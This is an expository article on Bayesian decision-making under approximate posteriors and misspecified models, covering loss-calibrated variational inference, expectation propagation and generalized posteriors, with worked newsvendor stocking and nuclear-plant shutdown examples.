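# Loss-Calibrated and Generalized Bayesian Inference for Decisions Under Misspecified Models

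## Bayesian decisions, approximate posteriors and wrong models

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data that represents uncertainty with probability distributions. The analyst writes down a family of models for how the data arise, puts a probability distribution on its unknown quantities, and updates that distribution when the data come in. In Bayesian decision theory, the analyst also specifies a loss, a number for how bad each action would be in each state of the world, and chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

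The procedure is optimal if the analyst computes the updated distribution exactly and the model family contains the process that generated the data. Exact computation is infeasible for many models in use, and hardly any model family contains the true process. Since the early 2000s, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have responded by modifying Bayesian updating. Loss-calibrated inference takes the decision's losses into account when approximating the updated distribution. Generalized Bayesian inference replaces the model's likelihood or changes its weight. Whether these methods improve a decision depends heavily on which of the two conditions has failed.

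### Inference first, decision second

Let $\theta$ be the unknown parameter and $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ the data. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes beliefs about $\theta$ before the data arrive. The likelihood $p(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability, or probability density, of the data at each value of $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

$$p(\theta\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

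The term "exact posterior" refers to this distribution for the stated prior and likelihood, whether or not the model is right. Averaging the model's forecasts over it gives the posterior predictive distribution, the forecast for a new observation $y$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta .$$

Suppose that action $a$ incurs loss $\ell(a,y)$ when the outcome is $y$. The Bayes action is the $a$ that minimizes $\int \ell(a,y)\,p(y\mid x)\,dy$. For common losses, it is a simple summary of the forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists the standard cases: the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error, and a quantile for absolute error that weights overprediction and underprediction differently.

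The loss does not appear in Bayes' rule. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) gives this as the reason the work is usually divided, with one person computing the posterior without knowing the loss and another using the posterior to make decisions.

The justification takes one line of algebra. Before any data arrive, the decision-maker could choose a whole rule $\delta$ that assigns an action to every possible data set. The Bayes risk of the rule is its loss averaged over the prior and over the data. With a loss $L(\theta,a)$ that depends on the parameter, Bayes' rule lets us regroup that average:

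$$\iint L(\theta,\delta(x))\,p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta\,dx=\int p(x)\left[\int L(\theta,\delta(x))\,p(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta\right]dx .$$

Each bracket involves only the action at one particular $x$, so minimizing each bracket separately minimizes the whole, and we only need to find the action for the data set we observe. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) states that a rule minimizes Bayes risk if and only if it minimizes posterior expected loss for almost every data set. The argument works for any loss. According to *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (2025), it holds even when an adversary picks the loss after seeing the data, provided the Bayes risk is defined with that loss.

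That regrouping depends on both conditions, because the bracket has to contain the exact posterior and the outer average runs over data sets as the model would generate them. If the data come from another process, the algebra still holds, but the minimized quantity is no longer the loss the decision-maker will incur. Grünwald (2023), in *The E-Posterior*, accepts that someone who fully believes the prior and the model can use a single posterior for every loss. But he warns that with convenient priors and wrong models, the posterior's estimate of how well a decision will do can be highly misleading, and the Bayes action "may lead to disastrous results".

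### Variational inference

The integral $p(x)$ in the denominator of Bayes' rule causes most of the computational trouble. For example, when data fall into $K$ clusters, it becomes a sum over all $K^n$ ways of assigning $n$ points to clusters. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the integral by drawing samples, which follow the exact posterior in the long run. Variational inference, reviewed in *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016), replaces sampling with optimization. The analyst picks a family $\mathcal Q$ of simple distributions and looks for the member closest to the exact posterior.

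Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log ratio of two densities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q[\log q(\theta)-\log p(\theta)] .$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, since the expectation runs over the first distribution only. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid x))$ seems to require the very posterior that nobody can compute, but writing $\log p(\theta\mid x)$ as $\log p(x,\theta)-\log p(x)$ gives

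$$\mathrm{KL}(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid x))=\mathbb E_q[\log q(\theta)]-\mathbb E_q[\log p(x,\theta)]+\log p(x),$$

and the troublesome $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $q$. The optimizer can ignore it and maximize what remains, with the sign flipped:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb E_q[\log p(x,\theta)]-\mathbb E_q[\log q(\theta)]=\mathbb E_q[\log p(x\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)).$$

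ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. The evidence is $p(x)$, and $\log p(x)$ equals the ELBO plus a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds $\log p(x)$. In the right-hand form, one term favours parameters that explain the data and the other penalizes distance from the prior. If $\mathcal Q$ contains every distribution, the maximizer is the exact posterior. Describing the posterior as the solution of an optimization problem matters for wrong models because it doesn't require any member of the model family to be true.

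In practice $\mathcal Q$ is often the mean-field family, which treats all parameters as independent. Blei and colleagues fit it to a two-dimensional Gaussian posterior with strong correlation and got the right means but variances that were too small. This happens because $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ penalizes $q$ heavily for putting mass where $p$ has little, but only mildly for missing places where $p$ has some. With two parameters of variance 1 and correlation 0.9, each fitted variance is $1-0.9^2=0.19$. The sum of the two parameters then has variance 0.38 instead of the exact posterior's 3.8, so a decision that depends on the spread of the sum can be poor, although one that needs only the means is unaffected.

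### What the exact posterior does when the model is wrong

A model is misspecified when no value of $\theta$ reproduces the distribution $g$ that generated the data. Jewson (2026) takes this to be the normal situation in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. In models with a fixed number of parameters, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong likelihood generally does not.

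With independent observations, each data point adds a term $\log p(x_i\mid\theta)$ to the log posterior. For large $n$ the average of these terms approaches its expectation under $g$, so the posterior odds between two parameter values behave roughly like

$$\frac{p(\theta_1\mid x)}{p(\theta_2\mid x)}\approx\exp\{n\,[\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta_2})-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_{\theta_1})]\}.$$

Any gap in KL divergence, however small, eventually decides the matter. The posterior piles up on the KL-closest parameter $\theta^*$, the one that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_\theta)$. (The truth now stands in the first slot. In variational inference the approximation does.)

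The posterior does not always concentrate on $\theta^*$. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set that may contain several points, and gave an example in which it never converges to a limiting distribution over that set. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, describes simulations of a different failure, which can occur when mixtures of the model's distributions lie outside the model family. The posterior then approaches a mixture that is closer to the truth than any single member of the family, instead of concentrating on $\theta^*$.

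Where $\theta^*$ is unique and the model is smooth, the behaviour is regular. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior becomes approximately normal, with its centre at the maximum likelihood estimate and covariance $V^{-1}/n$. Here $V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence at $\theta^*$. That covariance is supposed to express how far the estimate may lie from $\theta^*$. But over repeated data sets the estimate actually varies with covariance

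$$\tfrac1n\,V^{-1}JV^{-1},$$

where $J$ is the variance of the score, the derivative of $\log p(x_i\mid\theta)$ at $\theta^*$. Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, after the way $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. When the model is right, $J=V$, the sandwich collapses to $V^{-1}/n$, and the posterior's spread matches the sampling variance. When the model is wrong the two generally differ, and the posterior may be too narrow or too wide.

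Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a normal model with unknown mean and variance fixed at 1, fitted to data whose true variance is $\sigma^2$. Then $V=1$ and $J=\sigma^2$. If $\sigma=3$, a 95% credible interval (one holding 95% of the posterior probability) extends $1.96/\sqrt n$ to either side of the estimate, whose standard deviation is $3/\sqrt n$. The interval reaches 0.65 standard deviations each way, so it covers $\theta^*$ about 49% of the time, regardless of sample size. In a similar example with a wrong scale, *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) finds coverage of 56% in theory and 55% in simulation.

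### Approximation error and specification error

Two gaps separate the distribution an analyst uses from the one that generates the data. Approximation error is the gap between the exact posterior and the tractable distribution used in its place. Specification error is the gap between the model family and the true process.

Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, measure approximation error and specification error by comparing predictive distributions. The approximation error is the distance between the variational forecast and the exact posterior predictive distribution, and the specification error is the distance between the exact posterior predictive distribution and the true distribution. As data accumulate, the approximation error goes to zero but the specification error does not. The approximation error vanishes because the variational and exact posteriors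 both collapse onto the same $\theta^*$, so averaging over either one gives the same forecast in the limit.

Their simulations fit a Poisson model to counts with more variation than a Poisson distribution allows, and a 10-topic model to documents generated from 15 topics. In both cases, variational inference predicted about as well as MCMC on the larger data sets, and 200 documents were enough for the topic model. They conclude that someone who wants good predictions should work on the model before the approximation. But the theorem covers only the large-sample limit, and it assumes that the optimizer finds the global maximum of the ELBO. With little data per parameter, approximation error can still spoil a decision.

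Lacoste-Julien and colleagues give an example in which the only error comes from approximating the posterior. The operator of a nuclear plant has a posterior over the plant's unknown temperature, and the model is assumed to be correct. Most of the probability lies in a large peak at safe temperatures, with a small second peak around the critical temperature. Shutting down incurs a moderate loss, while running the plant too hot causes a meltdown, so the small peak is enough to make shutting down the Bayes action. A Gaussian fitted by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ fits the large peak and misses the small one, so an operator who relies on it keeps the plant running. A more accurate approximation would fix this error completely.

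For specification error alone, we need a wrong model whose posterior has an exact formula.

### A stocking decision with the wrong variance

A shop decides how much of a product to stock. It measures stock and demand relative to the usual level, so 0 means a usual day and negative values mean less than that. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Cao (2024), in *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification*, writes its cost as a pinball loss, an absolute error with different rates for ordering too little and too much. Suppose a missing unit costs nine times as much as a surplus one. After rescaling, the loss for stock $a$ and demand $y$ is

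$$\ell(a,y)=\begin{cases}0.9\,(y-a)&\text{if } y\ge a,\\ 0.1\,(a-y)&\text{if } y<a.\end{cases}$$

One more unit of stock saves 0.9 if demand exceeds $a$ and wastes 0.1 if it doesn't. The shop should add stock until the expected saving equals the expected waste, $0.9\,P(y>a)=0.1\,P(y<a)$, which happens when $P(y<a)=0.9$. The Bayes action is therefore the 0.9 quantile of the posterior predictive distribution.

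The shop models demand as $N(\theta,1)$, with a wide prior $N(0,100)$ on $\theta$. Demand actually follows $N(0,9)$, so the model can match the true mean but not the true standard deviation, which is 3 and which the model fixes at 1. After $n$ days with average demand $\bar x$, the posterior can be computed without approximation and is normal, with mean $n\bar x/(n+0.01)$ and variance $1/(n+0.01)$.

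The KL divergence from the truth to the model is $2.90+\theta^2/2$. It is smallest at $\theta=0$, where the posterior concentrates. The remaining 2.90 is specification error, which more data cannot remove. The posterior predictive distribution approaches $N(0,1)$, whose 0.9 quantile is 1.28, so the shop stocks 1.28, but the 0.9 quantile of real demand is $3\times1.2816=3.84$.

If demand is $N(0,\sigma^2)$ and the stock is $a=\sigma z$, the expected pinball loss works out to

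$$\sigma\,[\varphi(z)+z\,(\Phi(z)-0.9)],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Three cases matter.

| Stock | Demand assumed in the calculation | $z$ | Arithmetic | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | $N(0,1)$, the model | 1.28 | 1 × 0.1755 | 0.18 |
| 1.28 | $N(0,9)$, the truth | 0.427 | 3 × [0.364 + 0.427 × (0.665 − 0.9)] | 0.79 |
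| 3.84 | $N(0,9)$, the truth | 1.28 | 3 × 0.1755 | 0.53 |

Regret is the expected loss of the chosen action minus that of the best available one. Here it is about 0.265, which makes the shop's expected loss about 50% higher than necessary. The shop can't see this from its own calculations, which put the expected loss at 0.18, less than a quarter of the true figure. It runs short one day in three instead of the one day in ten it planned for.

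The posterior is too narrow by a factor of three, but correcting its width would hardly change the order. After 100 days with average demand near zero, the posterior variance is 0.01, the predictive variance is 1.01 and the stock is 1.29. Replacing 0.01 with the sandwich value of 0.09 raises the stock only to 1.34. Nearly all of the error arises because the model fixes the variance of daily demand at 1, which no distribution concentrated near $\theta=0$ can change.

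Letting the model learn the variance would fix the problem in this example, and according to Jewson's review, a better model would remove many of the difficulties caused by misspecification in general. The shop keeps its bad model here because analysts often can't see what is wrong with theirs or lack the resources to fix it.

### Where a decision loss can enter

An analyst who wants the loss to influence more than the final minimization can bring it in at four places.

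- The approximation. Loss calibration chooses the approximate posterior with the decision loss in the objective, so that it leads to good actions.
- The data term. A Gibbs posterior puts a loss on the data where Bayes' rule has the negative log-likelihood.
- The score of the averaged prediction. The analyst can choose the distribution over $\theta$ so that the averaged forecast does well under a scoring rule, a function that grades a probabilistic forecast against the outcome. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares such a posterior with the standard one in a seismic imaging problem. The two are almost identical when the model has the sensor positions right and differ substantially when it has them wrong.
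- The decision rule. Here the posterior stays as it is and the analyst corrects the step from forecast to action. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, train a neural network for that step. Cao adjusts predicted quantiles with held-out data, which cut the newsvendor loss by up to 47.3% on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C.

The list leaves out tempering because tempering doesn't use the decision loss. A power posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate, which changes only how much the data count relative to the prior. In the stocking problem, the posterior variance becomes $1/(\eta n+0.01)$, but the model's variance for daily demand stays at 1. For any fixed $\eta$, the stock still approaches 1.28 as the number of days grows.

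## Fitting an approximate posterior to the decision loss

No single Gaussian can reproduce both peaks of the plant operator's posterior. But the operator only needs to learn from the posterior whether a meltdown is likely enough to justify shutting down. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues argue that an approximation should get facts like this right, even if it fits the rest of the posterior less well.

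### Regret as a measure of approximation error

Write $p(\theta)$ for the exact posterior, $q(\theta)$ for the approximation, and

$$R_q(a)=\int q(\theta)\,L(\theta,a)\,d\theta$$

for the expected loss of action $a$ computed under $q$. Let $a_q$ be the action that minimizes $R_q$, and $a_p$ the one that minimizes $R_p$. The operator takes $a_q$, but the expected loss according to the exact posterior is $R_p(a_q)$. The regret discrepancy is the difference between that and the best achievable value:

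$$d_L(p\,\|\,q)=R_p(a_q)-R_p(a_p).$$

It is never negative, and it is zero whenever $q$ leads to an action as good as $a_p$, even if $q$ is very different from $p$. If the family $\mathcal Q$ contains the exact posterior $p$, then $p$ is a minimizer and loss calibration has no benefit.

KL divergence turns out to be a special case. Suppose the action is to announce a density $h$ for $\theta$, and the loss is $-\log h(\theta)$. Someone who believes $q$ expects a loss of $-\int q\log h\,d\theta$, which is smallest at $h=q$, and so announces $q$. The regret is then

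$$-\int p\log q\,d\theta+\int p\log p\,d\theta=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is right when the only task is to report a density. Ordinary variational inference minimizes the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, so it isn't calibrated even to that task.

Minimizing the KL divergence isn't calibrated to squared error either. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues show this for Gaussian process regression, which puts a prior directly on functions and has an exact Gaussian posterior with mean coefficients $\mu_p$. Acting on an approximation with mean $\mu_q$ gives a regret of $(\mu_q-\mu_p)^\top\Lambda(\mu_q-\mu_p)$, where the matrix $\Lambda$ depends on where the analyst needs predictions. The KL divergence penalizes the same difference, but replaces $\Lambda$ with the inverse posterior covariance, which doesn't depend on where predictions are needed. If $q$ can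 only have a few nonzero coefficients (a common way to save computation), the two criteria generally lead to different choices of coefficients. The KL choice takes little computation. For the regret choice, they found no method that avoids the $O(N^3)$ computation of the exact posterior mean, where $N$ is the number of data points, so calibrating the approximation would save no computation.

### Two Gaussians that keep the plant running

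Suppose the posterior for the power plant's temperature is $0.95\,N(0,1)+0.05\,N(6,1)$ and the plant melts down above 6. Shutting down has a loss of 1, running a plant that melts down has a loss of 100, and running a safe plant has no loss. The operator should shut down if the probability of a temperature above 6 exceeds 1%.

| Distribution | Probability above 6 | Expected loss of running | Decision |
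|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 2.5% | 2.5 | Shut down |
| $N(0,1)$, approximately the minimizer of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ | one in a billion | almost 0 | Keep running |
| $N(0.3,\,2.71)$, minimizer of $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ | 0.027% | 0.027 | Keep running |
| $N(4,1)$ | 2.3% | 2.3 | Shut down |

Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ gives the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the posterior. It is much wider than $N(0,1)$ and partly reflects the second peak, but its tail is still far too thin at 6. Both standard approximations therefore have a regret of $2.5-1=1.5$.

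The last Gaussian lies where the posterior has hardly any mass, yet its regret is zero. Every other Gaussian with more than 1% of its probability above 6 also has zero regret. With two actions, the regret discrepancy only separates the Gaussians that lead to the better action from those that don't, and it doesn't rank the Gaussians within either group. This makes it awkward as the only criterion for fitting $q$, and a $q$ chosen this way may be useless for any other decision.

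### From the loss to an algorithm

A more basic obstacle to minimizing $d_L$ directly is that it contains $R_p$, an average over the distribution nobody can compute. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues replace it with a bound, much as variational inference replaces $\log p(x)$ with the ELBO.

The first step is to turn the loss into a positive utility, $U(\theta,a)=M-L(\theta,a)$, where $M$ is a constant larger than any possible loss. The expected utility under the exact posterior is $G_p(a)=M-R_p(a)$, so the action that maximizes it also minimizes the expected loss $R_p(a)$. The change of sign matters because the next step gives a lower bound, and raising a lower bound helps only when maximizing.

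Now take the logarithm, which doesn't move the maximum, and multiply and divide by $q$ inside the integral:

$$\log G_p(a)=\log\int q(\theta)\,\frac{p(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. Therefore

$$\log G_p(a)\;\ge\;\int q(\theta)\log\frac{p(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta=-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\mathbb E_q[\log U(\theta,a)].$$

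The first term is the ELBO up to a constant, so the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)+\mathbb E_q[\log U(\theta,a)].$$

This is the usual variational objective with one extra term. The algorithm alternates between its two arguments, as the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm does:

1. Hold the action fixed and find the $q$ in $\mathcal Q$ that maximizes the sum.
2. Hold $q$ fixed and find the action that maximizes $\mathbb E_q[\log U(\theta,a)]$, the only term in which the action appears.

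One oddity is that the second step averages the logarithm of the utility instead of the utility itself, so the action it returns need not be the Bayes action under the final $q$. To avoid this, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues also give a linearized version. When $M$ is much larger than the losses, $\log(M-L)\approx\log M-L/M$, and the steps become

$$q\leftarrow\arg\min_{q\in\mathcal Q}\Big\{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\tfrac1M R_q(a)\Big\},\qquad a\leftarrow\arg\min_a R_q(a).$$

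Now the action is $a_q$, and the updates are usually easier to compute. But for moderate $M$, the algorithm no longer maximizes a true lower bound.

### The target moves with the action

The gap between $\log G_p(a)$ and the bound is another KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tilde p_a)$, measured from the utility-weighted posterior

$$\tilde p_a(\theta)=\frac{p(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)}{G_p(a)} .$$

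So the first step of the algorithm is ordinary variational inference with a different target. If $\mathcal Q$ contains $\tilde p_a$, the gap closes and each full round leaves the true expected utility at least as high as before. But when $\mathcal Q$ is restricted, as it is whenever loss calibration is needed, only the bound is sure to improve.

The weight depends on the current action and is largest at the parameter values where that action does well. In the plant example with $M=101$, running has utility 101 if the plant is cool and 1 if it is hot, while shutting down has utility 100 either way. If the current action is "keep running", the weighting cuts the probability of a hot plant from 2.5% to 0.025%. If it is "shut down", the weight is constant and the target is the plain posterior, whose best Gaussian fit is roughly $N(0,1)$. The algorithm ends up running the plant from either starting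 action.

Poor initialization isn't to blame, since the bound itself ranks the two actions in the wrong order:

| Action | $\log G_p(a)$ | Best bound with a Gaussian $q$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 4.605 | 4.554 | 0.051 |
| Keep running | 4.590 | 4.564 | 0.026 |

Shutting down has the higher expected utility, but its bound is looser. Weighting the posterior by the utility of running removes most of the hot half of the second peak, so a Gaussian fits the result better than it fits the posterior weighted by the utility of shutting down. This difference in fit makes the bound higher for running.

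Lacoste-Julien and colleagues observe a milder form of this in Gaussian process classification, where the gradient for $q$ has parts from the prior, the likelihood and the loss. The loss part pushes each prediction further towards the label the algorithm has already chosen, in proportion to the loss incurred if that label is wrong.

### Why the constant $M$ matters

Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the best action under any distribution, but it does change the logarithm of the utility. As $M$ grows, $\log(M-L)$ flattens, the term $R_q(a)/M$ in the linearized update vanishes, and the method becomes ordinary variational inference followed by the Bayes action under $q$. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore treat $M$ as a parameter that moves the method between the standard approach and a calibrated one.

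Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities*, work out what the dial does. Let $u\ge0$ be a utility whose smallest value is zero, and replace it by $\alpha u+\beta$ with $\alpha>0$. For $\beta>0$ the extra term becomes

$$\mathbb E_q[\log(\beta+\alpha u)]=\mathbb E_q\Big[\log\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,u\Big)\Big]+\log\beta .$$

Only the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ affects the fit. As $\beta\to\infty$, the expectation goes to zero and the calibration disappears. At $\beta=0$ the calibration is strongest, and $\alpha$ comes out of the logarithm as a constant, so the units of the utility no longer affect the fit. The recommendation is therefore to give the worst outcome a utility of exactly zero.

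That advice needs some care when the loss depends directly on $\theta$. With $M=100$ in the plant example, running a hot plant has utility zero, whose logarithm is $-\infty$. Every Gaussian puts some probability above 6, so $\mathbb E_q[\log U]$ for running is $-\infty$ and the algorithm would shut down any plant, however cool. In the problems Kuśmierczyk and colleagues consider, the utility depends on a future outcome $y$, and the algorithm averages it over $y$ under the model before taking the logarithm, so a single disastrous outcome lowers the average without making it zero. Even so, two analysts with the same preferences can get different approximations, and different actions, because they chose different zeros for utility.

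### Continuous decisions and unbounded losses

The original algorithm compared a few actions. An order quantity or a forecast can take any value, and its loss often has no maximum. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues couldn't apply their algorithm to regression because no finite $M$ exceeds unbounded losses such as squared error and pinball loss.

For continuous decisions, the extra term contains an average inside a logarithm inside another average:

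$$\mathbb E_q\Big[\log\int p(y\mid\theta)\,u(y,a)\,dy\Big].$$

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate both averages by simulation. They write each draw of $\theta$ as a smooth function of the settings of $q$ and fixed random noise, and each draw of $y$ as a smooth function of $\theta$ and more noise. A computer can then differentiate the whole expression, so they adjust $q$ and the action together by gradient ascent. The logarithm of a simulated average is a slightly biased estimate, but they found that it works well in practice.

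One of their two ways to handle an unbounded loss $\ell(y,a)$ is to linearize the logarithm, which turns the extra term into $-\mathbb E_q[\ell]/M$. $M$ then doesn't have to exceed every loss, because there is no longer a logarithm whose argument could be negative. They run ordinary variational inference first, compute the loss at each training point, and set $M$ to a high quantile of those losses, such as the 90th percentile. With the linearized term, the Bayes action often has a closed form, as it does in the stocking problem.

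The other is to use $u=e^{-\gamma\ell}$, with $\gamma$ equal to one over the same quantile. This is always positive and keeps the logarithm. But only linear transformations of a loss preserve the best action. Under the shop's model $N(0,1)$, the 90th percentile of the loss at a stock of 1.28 is about 0.30. Maximizing the expected value of $e^{-\gamma\ell}$ with the corresponding $\gamma$ gives a stock of about 0.92, because the exponential is hardly lower for a severe shortage than for a bad one. So the transformed utility is suitable for fitting $q$, but the final action should minimize the original loss, which is how Kuśmierczyk and colleagues evaluate their method.

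### Weighting by loss instead of utility

The name "loss-calibrated" also covers a method that weights the posterior in the opposite direction. Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019), in *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes*, skip the conversion to utilities and apply Jensen's inequality to the logarithm of the expected loss. For a strictly positive loss, their decision rule is

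$$\min_a\ \max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\ \Big\{-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\mathbb E_q[\log L(\theta,a)]\Big\}.$$

For each action, $q$ now approximates the posterior multiplied by the loss, which is largest where the action does badly. In the plant example, we add 1 to every loss to keep them all positive. For the action "keep running", weighting by loss then raises the probability of a hot plant from 2.5% to 72%, whereas weighting by utility lowered it to 0.025%.

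This leads to the right decision. Take $q=N(6.9,\,0.25)$, which lies almost entirely in the danger zone. For running, the expression in braces is at least 0.73 at this $q$. For shutting down, it cannot exceed $\log 2=0.69$ at any $q$, so shutting down attains the minimum over actions. But the optimizer has to find that $q$. If it stops at $N(0,1)$, which is another local maximum, the value for running is $-0.05$ and the rule keeps the plant running. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that practical algorithms can guarantee only local solutions.

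The loss version also has a logical weakness, because it minimizes a lower bound on the expected loss, and that bound can be low even when the expected loss is high. The utility version at least guarantees that the true expected utility is no lower than the bound.

In the stocking problem, the two weightings change the spread of the posterior in opposite directions. After four days with average demand of zero, the posterior for $\theta$ is about $N(0,0.25)$ and the shop stocks 1.43. Under the model, the expected loss from that stock is 0.18 if $\theta=0$, 0.26 if $\theta=1$ and 0.25 if $\theta=-1$. Weighting by loss therefore makes both tails heavier, the upper one slightly more so. Weighting by utility makes them lighter, because it puts more weight on values of $\theta$ for which 1.43 was a good choice.

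*On the Statistical Consistency of Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Decision-Making*, which appeared the same year, explains why someone might want the fatter tails. *On the Statistical Consistency of Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Decision-Making* (2019) treats loss weighting as one member of a larger family of risk-sensitive methods and relates it to a risk measure that combines mean and spread. The connection is easy to see by averaging the loss over the loss-weighted posterior:

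$$\frac{\mathbb E_p[L^2]}{\mathbb E_p[L]}=\mathbb E_p[L]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(L)}{\mathbb E_p[L]} .$$

The second term penalizes actions whose losses vary a lot, which is a form of caution that the original decision problem didn't ask for.

In both versions the weight depends on $\theta$ and the action but not on the data. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that it acts like a change of prior, so its influence should fade as data accumulate.

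### Neural networks and expectation propagation

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, add the utility term to a standard approximation based on dropout, which switches off random units on each pass through the network. For input $x_i$ and chosen label $h_i$, the term is

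$$\log\sum_c u(h_i,c)\;p(y_i=c\mid x_i,\theta).$$

Here $c$ runs over the possible labels, $p(y_i=c\mid x_i,\theta)$ is the network's predicted probability of label $c$, and $h_i$ is the label with the highest average utility across several dropout passes. Recorded labels enter training only through the likelihood, not through this term.

In a diagnosis example from the same work, the utility of a diagnosis is 2 minus its cost in units of £50, so the worst mistake has utility zero.

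| Diagnosis | Truly healthy | Truly mild | Truly severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mild | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Severe | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Suppose the network gives a patient probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for healthy, mild and severe. The expected utilities of the three diagnoses are 1.30, 1.46 and 1.37, so the choice is "mild", although "healthy" is the most likely condition. The utility term for this patient is $\log1.46$, and training increases it by moving probability towards "mild", even if the patient's recorded label is "healthy". In that case the likelihood term moves probability back towards "healthy", and the fitted network is a compromise between the recorded label and the network's own earlier choice.

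Cobb and colleagues prefer this to the common practice of giving important classes a larger weight in the log-likelihood. In their view, reweighting mixes the likelihood, which describes the noise in the data, with the utility, which describes the consequences of a mistake.

Morais and Pillow (2022), in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, keep the utility-weighted target but fit it with expectation propagation. This method writes the posterior as the prior times one likelihood factor per data point, and replaces each factor with a Gaussian-shaped one. To update a factor, the algorithm removes its current replacement, multiplies the true factor back in, finds the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the result, and works out which new replacement would produce it. Matching moments minimizes a KL divergence with the target as its first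 argument, so the fit is less prone to ignoring small peaks.

The loss-calibrated version of the algorithm treats the expected utility $U(\theta,a)$ as one more factor, alongside the $N$ data factors. Before updating the utility factor, the algorithm removes its current approximation. The remaining factors approximate the ordinary posterior, and the algorithm picks the best action under that posterior. The product of all $N+1$ approximate factors approximates the utility-weighted posterior. Because the utility factor is present while the algorithm updates the others, it also influences how they fit the data.

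Morais and Pillow reran the reactor problem with their own bimodal posterior. Variational inference, expectation propagation and loss-calibrated variational inference all led to leaving the reactor on, and only loss-calibrated expectation propagation led to shutting it down. The utilities in their version probably helped, because shutting down a reactor that is too hot earns the highest utility. Once the algorithm selects that action, the weighting enlarges the posterior peak at dangerous temperatures. In the version above, shutting down has the same utility at every temperature, so the weighting for that action has no effect.

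Loss calibration can also guide sampling. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) lists a 2015 importance-sampling method among the approaches that encourage high-utility decisions. According to Morais and Pillow, the method chooses where to draw samples so that a small number of them is unlikely to lead to a suboptimal action.

### How far an approximation is from a good decision

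These algorithms produce an approximation but don't measure how good the resulting decision is. Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, develops a theory for assessing this. An approximation $q$ is $\varepsilon$-adequate if its Bayes action has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under the exact posterior. When the Bayes action is unique, this is the same as $d_L(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$.

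Now start from some approximation $q_0$ and ask how much it would have to change before a different action $a$ became the best one. Plummer measures the change by

$$I_{q_0}(a)=\inf\{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0): a\text{ is a Bayes action under }q\}.$$

The repair radius is the smallest value of $I_{q_0}(a)$ among actions with regret of at most $\varepsilon$. It is zero if $q_0$ is adequate. For an adequate $q_0$, the failure radius is the smallest value of $I_{q_0}(a)$ among actions with regret above $\varepsilon$, and any distribution closer to $q_0$ than this radius is also adequate.

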